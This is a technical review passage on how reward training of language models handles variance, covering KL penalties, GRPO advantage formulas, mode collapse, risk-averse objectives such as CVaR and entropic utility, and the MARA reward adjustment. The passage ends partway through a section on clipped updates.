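# Variance aversion in the reward training of language models and its costs to answer quality

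## What does it mean for training to avoid variance?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. In a later stage, called reward training, a model writes answers to prompts, a scorer rates each answer with a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Variance aversion is a tendency of reward training to favour answers that score predictably over answers that might score much better or much worse. Developers sometimes create this tendency on purpose by penalising risk. It can also be a side effect of safeguards they added for other reasons.

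A policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Suppose policy A scores 6 out of 10 on every attempt. Policy B tries something more ambitious, which earns 10 half of the time and 3 the other half, and there is no way to tell in advance which attempts will work. B's average is 6.5, so training that counts only the average should end up with B. Training that ends up with A produces more predictable scores, but their average is half a point lower.

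### How reward training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop in detail. A developer draws a prompt from a large collection, and the model samples one or more complete answers. A scorer gives each whole answer a single number, the reward. The training algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average for comparable answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

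*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) describes GRPO as the de facto standard for training on automatically checked answers. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt. To calculate each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from that answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If a model attempts a maths problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

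For qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers from pairs that people or other AI systems have ranked. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. An answer whose reward is one point higher is therefore preferred about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward model's zero point has no meaning.

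A program can score answers that are simply right or wrong. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a maths checker that uses the algebra library SymPy to compare the model's result with a reference answer, and a code checker that runs the model's program against test cases. Such verifiable rewards are usually 1 or 0. Lambert's account of the best-known training recipes shows how their share has grown. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT relied on a reward model trained with comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. In 2024, Tülu 3 added a short final stage of verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 used verifiable rewards at large scale, followed by a final stage that combined them with rewards from a reward model.

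The standard training objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, which is the model before reward training. The reward term is an average, so it is risk-neutral and gives B a value of 6.5, the same as a policy that scored 6.5 every time.

### Four variances, and output diversity

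Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Reward training involves at least four quantities that vary, and a method can reduce the variance of one without changing that of the others.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the spread of the rewards a policy receives when it answers the same prompt many times. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers, which is 0 for A and 12.25 for B. The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, because the same reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's. It also depends on the units of the reward, so multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c².

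This variance across answers is a risk, but it is also what training learns from. When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update; the training run in *Olmo 3* discards such groups. Razin and colleagues prove something more general. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit, and the limit grows as the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, shrinks. The exponent is −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. (They warn against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates, the noise in the computed updates, which is the more familiar notion in reinforcement learning.)

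Prompts differ in difficulty, so the average reward varies from prompt to prompt even if a model always gives the same answer to each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to separate this variation from the variation across answers to the same prompt. The total variance is the variance of the per-prompt averages plus the average of the per-prompt variances. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance within each problem is 0.09, the variance between them is 0.16, and the total is 0.25. A model that solves both problems half of the time also has a total of 0.25, all of it within problems, so a penalty on total variance would treat the two models alike.

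A risk-averse method behaves differently depending on whether it pools prompts or treats them separately. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward within the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chaudhary and colleagues take those outcomes from a batch that covers many prompts, so they come mostly from hard prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR for each prompt separately and then averages across prompts, and it describes the earlier method as doing the same. The two versions can give different results even when rewards don't vary within a prompt. If a model always scores 9 on an easy prompt and 2 on a hard one, then at α = 0.5 the per-prompt version gives 5.5 and the pooled version gives 2.

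An algorithm can favour even success rates across prompts without an explicit risk term. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the advantage formula determines how the algorithm combines success rates from different prompts. REINFORCE, the simplest method, maximises the average success rate p. GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin(√p), which is concave below p = 0.5 and convex above it. GRPO therefore favours two prompts at 25% over one at 50% and one at 0%, but it also favours one at 100% and one at 50% over two at 75%.

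A single fixed answer can also receive different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for one plain answer about who created Superman differed widely. Scores from AI judges also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), noise from repeated calls on the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in single-answer scores. Repeating the exact text may miss some of the variation. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had AI judges rate travel plans for groups, first repeating the same text and then rewording it without changing the plan. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores on exact repeats, but rewording alone produced a variance of roughly 1.5 to 1.7 for medium and good plans that had to suit eight people.

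Noise of this kind can turn an answer's advantage from positive to negative, but it doesn't make the answer itself risky for the reader. Zheng and colleagues derive the probability that the sign is correct, assuming independent Gaussian errors. By their formula, if the noise variance equals the true variance in quality within a group of eight answers, the advantage of an answer one standard deviation better than average will have the wrong sign about one time in seven.

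Repetition does not remove every disagreement among graders. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared re-running one AI judge with switching between three. Re-running gave standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, and switching gave 0.100 to 0.221, which suggests that the judges apply different standards. A similar spread appears when one grader marks an answer on several criteria. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) penalise this spread in *RVPO*, and specify that they measure variance across objectives, not across sampled answers. Suppose one answer earns 10 for accuracy and 3 for formatting. Its mean is 6.5 and its variance 12.25, the same as policy B's, but chance plays no part because the reader gets an accurate, badly formatted answer every time. A penalty on this spread rewards balance between the criteria.

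*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated several of these variances on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation tasks marked from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the variance was 1.53 across prompts, 0.27 across answers to the same prompt and 0.95 across judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.39, 0.00 and 0.43. Because the 0.00 measures variance in scores, it can't show alone that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. Five judges may well give the same marks to ten quite different replies. The variance across answers is also not negligible everywhere. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that sampling a new answer produced about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answer again.

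Output diversity, the degree to which sampled answers to one prompt differ in content, is therefore distinct from reward variance. Ten different valid proofs of a theorem all score 1, so diversity is high and reward variance is zero. Rewards can also vary when answers barely differ, as when two solutions score 1 and 0 because one has a wrong final digit. *MMR1* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing training prompts, measures the variance of outcomes and the diversity of solution paths separately. The method in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) raises reward variance by adjusting only the scores, leaving the answers and the average reward unchanged.

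### Three ways to value a gamble

Work on risk-averse and risk-seeking training often uses three formulas, each of which turns a spread of rewards into one number that training can maximise. The values below are for the two policies under each formula, with the plain average and a best-of-four rule included for comparison.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 6 | 6.5 |
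| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6 | 5.28 |
| Entropic objective, κ = −1 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Entropic objective, κ = +1 | 6 | 9.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Expected best of four answers | 6 | 9.56 |

The variance penalty formula is the average reward minus λ times the variance. B is worth 6.5 − 12.25λ and falls behind A once λ exceeds about 0.041. Whether a given λ is large or small depends on the scale of the rewards. If the same scores were out of 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.41. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that the formula appeals to practitioners in manufacturing because they want a single interpretable setting for overall variability.

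The variance penalty is flawed because it counts unusually high scores against a policy as well as unusually low ones. A third policy that scores 6 or 10 with equal chance never does worse than A, but its mean is 8 and its variance is 4, so it ranks below A once λ exceeds 0.5. The penalized value also has no lower limit. At λ = 0.5, B's value is 0.375, far below the worst score B can get.

The entropic objective, (1/κ) log E[exp(κ r)], avoids both faults. It goes back to Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on exponential utility. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the objective approaches the plain average as κ approaches 0, the highest possible reward as κ grows, and the lowest as κ falls far below 0. Negative κ is therefore risk-averse and positive κ is risk-seeking. At κ = −1, the 3s dominate the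 expectation and B is worth about 3.7. At κ = +1, the 10s dominate and B is worth about 9.3. B becomes worth less than A when κ falls below about −0.083.

For κ near zero, the entropic objective is roughly the average plus κ/2 times the variance, so slight risk aversion amounts to a variance penalty with λ = −κ/2. The thresholds of κ = −0.083 and λ = 0.041 fit that rule. At κ = −1 the approximation is poor, giving 0.375 when the true value is 3.7. Montero and colleagues use the same entropic formula but average over criteria instead of answers. At the equivalent setting, their soft minimum would also value the accurate, badly formatted answer at 3.7 if applied to the raw marks, but in practice they standardise the scores on each criterion first.

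CVaR counts only the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst half of B's outcomes are all 3s, so at α = 0.5 B is worth 3. For other levels, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent form, the maximum over a threshold η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − r, 0)]. For any α of 0.5 or more, this gives B a value of 10 − 3.5/α, which exceeds 6 only when α is above 0.875. A therefore wins if the objective excludes even slightly more than the best eighth of the outcomes.

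The comparison changes when there are several attempts at the same prompt. Four draws from B include at least one 10 with probability 15/16, so the expected best score is 10 − 7/16, or about 9.56, while four draws from A are all 6s. With verifiable rewards of 1 and 0, the expected best of k draws is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gain requires a way to pick out the best answer. A user who sees only one draw from B gets a worse answer than A's half the time.

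### Where caution enters

Reward training can become cautious in four ways. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and its formula doesn't include the variance of rewards. Clipped updates limit the credit for moving a token's probability too far from its value under the policy that sampled the answer. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* includes both the KL penalty and clipping in its formula for GRPO. Uncertainty penalties depend on the variance across estimates of the reward. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, penalize departures from the reference model more heavily where the reward is harder to estimate. Risk-averse objectives replace the average reward with a formula such as CVaR. Only these objectives penalize B because its reward varies.

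## Do average-reward training and the KL penalty narrow a model's answers?

Training that counts only the average reward can concentrate a model on one answer, even when other answers are just as good. This makes the model's answers less diverse, but it may not change the variance of the rewards at all. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time was therefore not necessarily trained with a penalty on risk.

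### How plain averages narrow the answers

The average reward is the sum of each possible answer's probability times its reward, so it is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from an answer that scores 0.8 to one that scores 0.9 raises the average by 0.001, whether the better answer started at 1% or at 98%. If one answer scores higher than all the others, the policy with the highest average reward gives that answer every time.

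Ties are common with verifiable rewards, because every correct answer scores 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the average reward is therefore the same for all policies that are always correct. A policy that repeats one correct proof scores 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand different ones. The objective favors neither policy, so how much variety remains after training depends on how the algorithm optimizes it.

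Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse a model that chooses from a fixed list of K correct options and one wrong option, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. They prove that, with probability 1, training drives the probability of a single correct option towards 1 and the probability of every other option towards 0. The theorem covers REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO, both without a KL penalty and with sufficiently small steps.

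A feedback loop causes the narrowing. In this version of REINFORCE, each correct sample raises the probability of the option the model happened to pick and lowers the rest, so that option comes up more often and is raised again. In GRPO, answers get zero advantage when the whole group scores 1. When a group contains a failure, every correct answer gets the same positive advantage, so the correct option with the most copies gets the largest total increase. The theorem describes the limit of endless training on a short list of options, so it doesn't show how fast a real language model would narrow.

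Sampling luck isn't necessary for the loop. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, assume exact updates in continuous time and group answers by their final outcome. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage, the ratio between two outcomes changes according to

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Each advantage carries a factor of the outcome's own probability. Of two outcomes with equal positive advantages, the more common one therefore pulls ahead. (The paper's abstract describes the rate as linear in the difference between the rewards, which doesn't match this theorem.)

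Suppose two equally good correct answers have probabilities of 45% and 5%, and a wrong answer has the other 50%. The ratio between the correct answers starts at 9:1. Solving the equation for this case gives a ratio of about 80:1 by the time the wrong answer's probability has dropped to 1%, and about 250:1 at 0.1%.

With equal rewards, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks along with the failure rate, so the ratio grows more and more slowly. Under exact updates, a model that never fails would not change at all. Sinha and colleagues' description of this growth as exponential and collapse as inevitable is therefore too strong for equal rewards. In Dang and colleagues' REINFORCE, the drift continues after the model stops failing, because random sampling still changes the probabilities.

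The same factor can hold back an answer that is better but rarer. Suppose a common answer has probability 60% and reward 0.8, a rare one has probability 5% and reward 1, and everything else scores 0. The average reward is 0.53, so the advantages are 0.27 and 0.47. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.162 and about 0.024, so the common answer becomes more likely relative to the better one. With exact updates the better answer would eventually recover, because the common answer's advantage turns negative once it dominates, but a model that learns from a limited number of samples may stop producing the better answer before then.

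Reward training can narrow a model's answers even when the answers it drops are just as good. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a model moved through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward, where 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. The model, trained with GRPO, reached both end points early in training but ended up choosing the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus.

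They then divided each reward by the share of the group that had reached the same outcome, which cancels the probability factor. With this change, the two end points kept comparable frequencies. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions the trained model could find. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the change raised that share from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from under 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

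That is good evidence that frequency weighting limits coverage, but the comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't show how many solutions the untrained model would have found. The correction has a drawback when rewards are graded. In theory it makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so an answer worth half as much as the best one still appears half as often. It also requires outcomes that a program can count, which rules out most essays and advice.

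Uniform output is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion. A better test is whether training gives up a higher average score, such as policy B's, for a more reliable one.

### The policy that the KL penalty specifies

The KL penalty changes the objective, and for a single prompt it is possible to write down the best policy exactly. Let π(y) be the policy's probability for answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

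J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Now define a candidate policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the unique optimum. Training starts from the reference probabilities and ideally multiplies each by exp(r/β).

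GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study this optimum through the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. Two correct answers that start at 9:1 stay at 9:1 for every positive β. If the rewards differ, a smaller β changes the ratio more. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same gap multiplies it by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

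The table gives the ratio of the common answer to the rare one at the optimum, for a pair that starts at 9:1.

| β | Equal rewards | Rare answer scores 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:1 | 8.1:1 |
| 0.1 | 9:1 | 3.3:1 |
| 0.0455 | 9:1 | 1:1 |
| 0.01 | 9:1 | 1:2,447 |
| 0.001 | 9:1 | 1 : 3 × 10⁴² |

When β is large, the penalty keeps the familiar answer more likely even though it scores lower. When β is small, almost all the probability goes to the higher-scoring answer. Both answers remain likely only in a fairly narrow range of β between these extremes. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the switch in a simulation with two groups of good answers. The formula predicted it at β ≈ 0.132, and the group that the trained policy made more likely changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

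The strength of the penalty in practice depends on the reference model as well as β. For rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman calculates the β at which the optimum is correct 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference model is correct on 10% of attempts and 0.45 if it is correct on half of them. If the reference model is already correct on 90%, no finite β gives this result, because every finite β raises the optimum's success rate above 90%.

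### Is the penalty an aversion to variance?

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The optimum multiplies the density at each reward r by exp(r/β). Completing the square gives another normal distribution, with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance. At β = 1, the mean reward rises by 1 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and by 4 if they have a standard deviation of 2.

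The KL penalty therefore does not change the spread of rewards in this case, and the improvement is largest where the spread is widest. A variance penalty would instead discourage a wide spread. Real rewards usually have a maximum, so their variance must shrink as the average approaches it, though it can rise first. A model that starts at 10% correct has a reward variance of 0.09, which climbs to 0.25 at 50% and returns to 0.09 at 90%.

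The same is true of a single answer whose score is uncertain. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe answer that always scores 6 and an uncertain one that graders score as 10 or 3 with equal chance. The objective includes only the expected score, so the uncertain answer has an advantage of 6.5 − 6 = 0.5. At β = 1, the optimal model gives the uncertain answer 1.65 times as often as the safe one, and at β = 0.1, about 148 times as often.

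The KL-penalised objective is even risk-seeking in one sense, because training can exploit variance in the reference model's answers. Its highest attainable value is β log Z = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], which is the entropic objective with κ = 1/β applied to the reference model's rewards. Suppose the reference model scores 10 half of the time and 3 the other half, and the scores belong to different answers. At β = 1, the optimal model gives the answers that score 10 about 99.9% of the time and incurs a penalty of about 0.69, for an objective value of about 9.3. If the reference model always scores 6, training has no better answers to select, and the value stays at 6.

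The KL penalty discourages a model from departing from the reference model's usual outputs. If the best answers are unusual, this affects users much as risk aversion would, since both keep the model close to ordinary text. But unlike risk aversion, the KL penalty allows an ordinary answer that is risky and discourages an unusual one that is reliably good.

### A worst case over changes to the reward

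*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) offers another way to read the penalty, as protection against an opponent who alters the reward. For the KL penalty the argument is short. Let the opponent subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each answer, where negative amounts are bonuses. The opponent may choose any amounts that satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1,

where the expectation runs over the reference model's answers. For a given policy π, the most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and its average under the policy is exactly β times the KL divergence. The average reward minus the KL penalty therefore equals the policy's average reward after the worst permitted change.

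An answer that training has made ten times as likely as it was in the reference model loses β log 10, or 2.3β. Answers that training has made rarer receive a bonus. The constraint also limits how much the opponent can deduct from any one answer, depending on how common the answer was in the reference model. The largest possible deduction is 4.6β for an answer with a reference probability of 1% and 13.8β for one with a probability of one in a million. A high score is therefore safer to rely on for common text than for text that the reference model almost never writes.

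At the optimum, the opponent's changes make all answers equally valuable. In the example with 10s and 3s at β = 1, the opponent takes about 0.7 from each 10 and adds about 6.3 to each 3, so both end up at 9.3, the same number as in the risk-seeking calculation. The two readings are compatible because they concern different distributions. The entropic formula gives the spread of the reference model's rewards a value above its average, while the worst case concerns errors in the reward for the policy that training produces.

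So the KL penalty does contain a form of pessimism about possible errors in the reward, but it does not account for how widely rewards vary across answers. It also treats reliable and unreliable rewards alike, because the reward changes it allows for depend only on β and the reference probabilities. A rare answer that a program has proved correct faces the same potential deduction as an equally rare answer that a reward model has overrated. With rewards from a reliable checker, much of this protection may be unnecessary.

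### When raters prefer familiar text

The 9:1 result assumes that two equally good answers get equal rewards. A reward model trained on human comparisons may instead give the more familiar one a higher reward. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls this preference "typicality bias" and tests for it in human ratings. When raters had marked two answers to the same prompt as equally correct, they still tended to judge one more helpful overall if a base model, trained only to predict text, assigned it the higher probability.

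The effect on the optimum follows from one substitution. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α measures the strength of the bias. Then

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

The reference probability now has an exponent above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with a probability ratio of 9:1 move to 81:1. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the ratio exceeds 500,000:1. Lowering β increases the ratio further, whereas without the bias it would stay at 9:1.

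Some of α may reflect quality rather than bias, because answers with the same mark for correctness can differ in clarity or completeness, and more probable text may be easier to read. α has the same effect on variety either way, but only the part that is bias is a loss. The mechanism also needs a learned reward, so it can't explain why models lose variety when a program checks their answers.

### Collapse compared with what?

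GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is often a collapsed policy, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would produce one. In the version published at ICLR, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), they say that the optimum tends to concentrate on a single region of high reward when β is small or verifiable rewards are equal. Other results appear to contradict this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a formal proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct options keep the proportions they had at the start.

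All three start from the same kind of optimum but compare it with different things. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* compares it with a policy that gives some answers zero probability. The optimum never does this to an answer the reference model can produce, because exp(r/β) is always positive. This guarantee is correct, but it has little practical meaning when the probability can be as low as 10⁻⁴³.

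Dang and colleagues compare training with a KL penalty to training without one. In their setting, training without the penalty collapses the correct options to one, so keeping the starting proportions is a clear improvement. GX-Chen and colleagues compare the penalty's result with a policy that gives every high-reward answer a high probability. By that standard, a 9:1 split between two correct answers is already poor, and a penalty that preserves it does not help.

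When good answers earn equal rewards, the KL penalty preserves the reference model's variety among them and adds none. According to Dymetman, as β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the distribution one would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. So neither perfect accuracy nor this objective requires any loss of variety among the correct answers.

When rewards differ, the claim of GX-Chen and colleagues holds even relative to the reference model. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, and at β = 0.001 a meaningless difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Banerjee and colleagues' reward models disagreed widely, so at a β that small, noise in the scores could determine which of two equally good answers the trained model still gives.

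### Why training can miss the optimum

The formula describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The best policy has the same ratio of 1s to 2s in all these runs, so it can't explain why some settled on different numbers. The feedback loop from sampling was probably part of the cause.

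Dymetman gives another reason, which applies when a model cannot represent the optimum. A network can easily memorise one correct answer token by token, but to reproduce the reference model's exact proportions across all correct answers, it has to coordinate its choices at every point where the answers branch. When β is small, the reward term outweighs the KL penalty, so a slightly more accurate policy scores higher on the training objective even if it has lost nearly all its variety.

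In a toy example, the answers are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it chooses the third. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on the single sequence 0, 0, 0. The same limited policy could have matched the reference model's mix of correct answers much more closely, but it would have made more errors.

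Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction for real models. It may also apply to policies that can represent the optimum. One such policy still collapsed at small β when trained by gradient ascent, because the steep early gains in accuracy pulled it towards a narrow solution.

Training code can also fail to follow the gradient of the stated objective. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so training estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimators, each of which a developer can either subtract from the reward or add to the loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Both estimators give the right KL divergence on average, but only one of the four combinations, the simple log ratio subtracted from the reward, also gives the right gradient.

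GRPO usually adds a different estimator of the KL penalty to the loss. Automatic differentiation then leaves out the effect of policy changes on which answers are sampled, so the updates don't optimise the intended objective. In Shah and colleagues' tests on models with seven and eight billion parameters, this version trained stably, but models trained with the correct gradient performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

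GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect estimate the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The optimum for a forward penalty is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally good answers still keep their reference ratio, but unequal ones separate far less than under the usual penalty. If the reference model is equally likely to give two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, the forward penalty leads to a ratio of about 200:1, compared with 10⁴³:1 for the usual penalty. Clipped updates further distort the course of training in ways that neither formula includes.

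### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

A common explanation for collapse is that the reverse KL divergence, the form usually used, is "mode-seeking". When a distribution cannot match a target with several peaks, minimising the reverse divergence makes it fit one peak, while minimising the forward divergence makes it spread over all of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety in GRPO to this property in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also calls the reverse form mode-seeking and proposes alternatives.

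GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from simple distributions, such as a single bell curve. A flexible enough model can match a target with several peaks under either form of KL, so the variety of its answers depends on whether the target has several peaks. In their simulations, each form produced both varied and narrow policies, depending on β and the rewards.

The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* partly supports this reply. Li and colleagues treat GRPO as the limit of training with an entropy bonus that shrinks to zero, and say that the target becomes a single highest-reward answer. If so, the target is narrow regardless of the direction of the KL divergence. But when rewards are only 1 or 0, the target in this limit is an even spread over all correct answers. A collapse to one of them must then come from the training process or from the model's limitations, and Dymetman's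 toy example shows that the model's limitations can be enough.

To counter the narrowing, Li and colleagues add a squared-error term to GRPO as a stand-in for the forward KL divergence. The term pulls the policy's relative probabilities within each group of answers towards proportions set by the rewards. On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, it raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. The gain shows that matching a spread of answers can help find better ones, but it doesn't establish that the direction of the KL divergence caused the narrowing.

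### Adjusting the reward to even out good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the target itself, which they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Within each batch, the algorithm finds the good answer z that the reference model considers most probable. It leaves the rewards below the threshold unchanged and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

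r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference. Suppose the reference model favors one correct answer over another by 9:1, and β = 0.1. The common answer keeps its reward of 1, the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22, and the optimum gives both the same probability. At β = 0.001, a reward of only 1.002 is enough for the rare answer, because small differences in reward have large effects at that setting. The target no longer reflects differences in quality above the threshold, so an excellent answer and one that barely passes become equally likely.

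Many MARA runs on the task of picking 1 or 2 reached a nearly even split and remained as accurate as ordinary training. The results on open-ended writing are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

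| Method | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA did not improve semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. MARA's forward version produced more distinct answers than RLOO, by about twice the standard error of the difference, but the reverse version's lead was well within the noise. Both versions scored higher with a reward model not used in training, which suggests that the wider search didn't reduce quality.

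*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) also applies MARA to a model that designs drug molecules, where the aim is to find many different molecules that score above a threshold. On one task, MARA raised the number found from 6,569 to 6,834. On a stricter version, it raised the number from 1,614 to 1,796, though results varied widely between runs. A measure of broad chemical variety stayed level or fell slightly. On another task, a different reward weight reversed the order, with 1,488 molecules for the standard method and 1,404 for MARA. The paper's project page describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts. The simple number task fits that description much better than the other two.

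MARA can only raise the probability of answers that the model samples, so it does not help good answers that never come up. It also weakens the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with the usual KL penalty, their adjustment is equivalent to penalizing every good answer as if it were as common in the reference model as z. This is harmless if a program has checked the answers. If a reward model has scored them, MARA removes the extra penalty on unusual text with high scores, where a mistaken score is most likely to go unnoticed.

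## Do cautious update rules hold back unlikely answers?

Clipped updates limit how far the policy moves in response to one batch of answers, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Clipping slows the rise in probability of unlikely tokens (the words or parts of words a model picks one at a time) much more than that of likely ones. Looser limits usually preserve variety, but the evidence that they improve individual answers is mixed.

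### Why training takes small steps

Generating answers is slow, so developers usually compute several updates from each batch. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, and the algorithm made 16 updates from them. After the first update, the answers come from an outdated policy. Their advantages are also noisy, since each depends on only 16 rewards. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software that generates answers and the software that computes updates can also give the same token different probabilities, even with identical parameters.

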